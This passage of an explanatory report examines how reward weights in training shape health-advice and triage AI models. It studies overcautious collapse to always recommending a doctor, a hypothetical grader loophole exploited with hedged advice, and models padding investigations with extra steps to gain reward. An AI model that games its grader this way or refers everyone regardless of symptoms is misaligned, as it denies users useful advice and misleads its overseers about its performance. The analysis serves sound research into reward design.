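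The researchers included recall because missing an emergency is worse than over-triage, but the added penalty is smaller than the formula suggests. Each vignette is worth 1/45 of accuracy, so any error lowers the score by 0.019. Fifteen vignettes are emergencies, and missing one lowers the score by a further 0.010 through recall. A missed emergency counts only about 1.5 times as much as any other error.

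The best evolved program recognised 97% of emergencies, up from 60% for the best starting program, and accuracy rose from 77.3% to 87.1%. Per run, it caught five or six more emergencies and made about one more mistake on the other cases. That would be an improvement under almost any relative weighting of the two errors, so it is little evidence of the bonus's effect. These scores also come from the same 45 vignettes on which the program evolved. On 48 vignettes from another source, it recognised every emergency, but accuracy fell to 75.1% because it over-triaged many other cases.

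A second experiment used hospital records, with separate cases for the final test. The program with the highest score under-triaged 21.6% of patients and over-triaged about 16%. A more cautious program under-triaged only 15.8% but over-triaged about 31%, or roughly 2.5 extra over-triages for each under-triage avoided. It also recognised 80% of the most urgent patients, compared with 53% for the top-scoring program. It scored lower because the scoring formula counted under-triage by one level as only about 1.4 times as bad as over-triage by one level, or twice as bad for the most urgent patients. At a ratio of 10:1, the more cautious program would have been better on these records.

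### Few direct tests on language models

Few published studies seem to have trained a language model to give health advice with explicit, unequal penalties for the two errors. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) comes close. It trains agents to act as general practitioners, who order tests and then either treat the patient or refer them to a specialist. A "safety cost" covers both missed and needless referrals. Its weight rises quickly during training when the agent breaks the safety limit, up to a maximum of 6 so that it doesn't overwhelm the other goals. The weight applies to both errors together, so the maximum of 6 doesn't mean that one error counts six times as much as the other.

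Zhan and colleagues weight misses and false alarms separately, but for diagnoses rather than advice. Their score weights a missed condition at 0.70 and an unsupported one at 0.30, a ratio of about 2.3:1. They then turn the score into a reward by setting everything below 0.85 to zero, which removes much of the difference. If a patient has one condition and the model names it along with a wrong one, the score is 0.77 and the reward is zero, the same reward as for missing the condition. The asymmetry remains in some longer lists. If there are two conditions, naming both plus a wrong one earns full credit, but naming only one earns nothing.

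The trained model diagnosed 37.1% of cases correctly, compared with 24.7% before reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues didn't test other weights, so the improvement can't be credited to the 70:30 split.

The same study also shows that training can move an operating point in an unwanted direction. The model also had to flag images that showed the wrong body part or came from the wrong kind of scan. It earned up to 0.90 for a correct warning and lost 0.10 for a false one. After reinforcement learning, false warnings fell from 3.9% to 2.2%, but the share of wrong body parts the model caught also fell, from 73% to 53%. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the training examples, which could combine several faults, gave the model too little practice in telling them apart.

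Equal penalties can also make a model too reluctant to act. *When2Speak* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to decide when to speak in a group conversation. Ordinary training gave interruptions and missed chances to help the same penalty, and the resulting models stayed silent too often. The study then used reinforcement learning with separate weights for the two errors.

### Prices that nobody chose

Developers often train chatbots on human ratings or on rubrics like HealthBench's. These methods set a cost ratio even if nobody discusses one. It can be worked out from the average scores for four kinds of answer:

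ratio = (needed referral − false reassurance) / (justified reassurance − needless referral)

Suppose raters give a needed referral 9 out of 10, false reassurance 2, justified reassurance 8 and a needless referral 7. The model then loses 7 points for false reassurance and 1 for a needless referral, a ratio of 7:1. If raters gave needless referrals 6, the ratio would be 3.5:1. If they gave them 8, a needless referral would lose no points and the model would have no reason to reassure anyone. A one-point change in the score for needless referrals can therefore matter more than any change in the score for false reassurance.

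When raters only choose the better of two answers, the relative weight of the two errors depends on the level of risk at which they start to prefer the cautious answer to the reassuring one. If they are evenly split on messages with a 5% risk of illness, false reassurance implicitly counts 19 times as much as a false alarm. But raters usually judge the message alone and never learn who turned out to be ill. If a symptom sounds more alarming than it is, they will favor referrals at a true risk far below the one they have in mind.

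Rubrics can weight the same error differently in different conversations, so a model trained on the points could learn to be cautious about strokes in one kind of conversation and relaxed about them in another. Rubrics can also discourage models from admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues note that the rubric for WildBench, a general benchmark, may score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

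A developer could check for these problems before training by writing the four kinds of answer for a few hundred cases and calculating the ratio from the grader's scores.

### When the model sends everyone to a doctor

The most obvious danger of penalising false reassurance is that the model learns to send everyone to a doctor. Elkan's analysis shows that this is the best policy, whatever the risk, when a needless referral scores no worse than correct reassurance. Raters create this situation when they give both answers the same score.

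Even with a sensible weighting of the two errors, a model can also learn to send everyone to emergency care if too many of the training cases are emergencies. With a 10:1 weighting and emergencies making up half the cases, sending everyone earns an average reward of 0.45, while perfect advice earns 0.50. The model can get 90% of the maximum reward without learning anything about symptoms. If 2% of the cases are emergencies, sending everyone earns −0.078, so the model has to learn whom to reassure.

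A model that learns to always recommend a doctor may be unable to recover. If all its answers to a case recommend one, they get the same reward, and a method like GRPO has no difference to learn from. Moon cites a finding by Che and colleagues (2026) that reinforcement learning can collapse to always abstaining, which in a health chatbot would mean always recommending a doctor.

Bad handling of missing information can have the same effect. When Sviridov and colleagues tried the more cautious program from the hospital records experiment on outside vignettes, it classified everyone as an emergency. One of its rules treated a missing blood pressure reading as zero, which would indicate an emergency. Most chatbot users don't report their blood pressure, so a consumer product with a rule like this would classify most of them as emergencies regardless of their symptoms.

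Sending everyone to a doctor is sometimes the right policy. If a model can barely tell sick people from well ones and a miss is hundreds of times as bad as a false alarm, no reward will produce a better policy until the model can distinguish the two groups more accurately.

**Capping false alarms.** A developer can train the model to catch as many emergencies as possible while keeping the false-alarm rate below a limit. During training, the penalty for false alarms rises until the model meets the limit. Developers don't have to agree on a cost ratio first, but the limit still implies a range for it. In the second section's example, a limit of 15% selects the original cut-off, which catches 18 of 20 emergencies with 147 false alarms. Compared with the next higher cut-off, this adds 24.5 false alarms per extra emergency caught. Moving to the next lower cut-off would add 245 per extra emergency.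 The limit is right only if the cost ratio is between 24.5:1 and 245:1. If emergencies were ten times rarer, both figures would be about ten times higher.

Sviridov and colleagues used a simpler guard on their 45 vignettes, rejecting any program with accuracy below 50%. A program that called every case an emergency would score 33% on these vignettes and be rejected, but it would pass on a test made up mostly of emergencies. Qiang and colleagues faced a similar problem because their classifier can defer uncertain cases to staff, and it could avoid every error by deferring everyone. They added a penalty that applies when the model's average confidence falls below a target. When the least certain fifth of patients were deferred, under-triage among the rest was 4.7%, about half the rate for all patients.

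The rewards for deferring in the study by Zhan and colleagues also change during training. Deferring a case that is beyond the model earns 0.15 at the start and 0.45 later, and deferring any other case loses 0.05. About 15% of the training cases are beyond the model, so deferring everything would lose an average of 0.02 per case early on, when the model is most likely to settle on an easy policy. Later, deferring everything would gain an average of 0.025 per case, but by then a model that can diagnose even a modest share of cases earns much more.

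When a model must either reassure or refer, adding *w* to the reward for correct reassurance has the same effect as subtracting *w* for a needless referral, because either way reassuring a well person scores *w* more than referring them. The choice matters more for human graders, who may find it easier to recognise good reassurance than to mark down a cautious answer. Graders should judge reassurance by whether it was reasonable given the message, rather than by how things turned out, because unforeseeable outcomes would make the reward noisy.

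A model could exploit a loophole in this guard by telling everyone that their problem is probably minor but that they should see a doctor if they are worried. A lenient grader might accept this as reassurance for people who are well and as a referral for those who are ill. The grader could close this loophole by assigning each answer a single level of urgency before seeing the correct level.

A model that asks a useful question first can avoid both errors, and it may not need a special reward for asking. The table shows the expected reward if only the final advice counts, using the earlier example of follow-up questions with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, with the two errors weighted 10:1.

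| Chance of serious illness | Reassure at once | Refer at once | Ask, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | −0.089 | −0.011 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.010 | 0.072 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.560 | 0.532 |

At 10%, asking multiplies the expected reward by seven, even without a bonus. At 1% and 60%, the model gets a higher expected reward by giving its advice immediately. A bonus of 0.05 for asking would make it the best choice in all three rows, including the one where the person may need an ambulance. Rewarding the final advice is therefore safer than rewarding the question, as long as training covers whole conversations. If a grader scores each reply separately, a question gets no reward and the model learns not to ask.

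Zhan and colleagues make the reward for a correct diagnosis depend on how much the model investigated. When a case includes images, a correct diagnosis is rewarded with 0.10 if the model has obtained none of the specialist reports on them and 1.00 if it has obtained them all. After training, the model obtained 73% of the available test findings, up from 57%. It also took 7.6 more steps per case, but the number of steps that revealed something new rose by only 0.8. Some of the extra steps were literature searches, but these were limited to three per case, so they can't account for most of the increase, and each of the other steps could be a test for a patient.

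*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) reports other attempts that went wrong. Two reinforcement learning methods made a model gather too little information when it handled requests for repeat prescriptions. When the researchers tried to repair a model that handled high-risk cases badly, one method made it ask for less information and the other made it ask for too much, which harmed its handling of harmless cases.

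Sviridov and colleagues had better results with programs that decide what to ask and when to stop. They scored the programs on the accuracy of the final answer and allowed at most eight questions. With Llama-3-70B, an older Meta model, accuracy on medical exam cases rose from 58.6% to 62.2%, and the model generated two thirds less text. The best program tended to ask about onset, duration, severity, risk factors and family history.

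The models in all three studies learned from recorded cases or simulated patients, and the British trial found that simulated patients were a poor substitute for real people. A chatbot trained on simulated patients may learn to wait for an answer from a frightened person who never replies.
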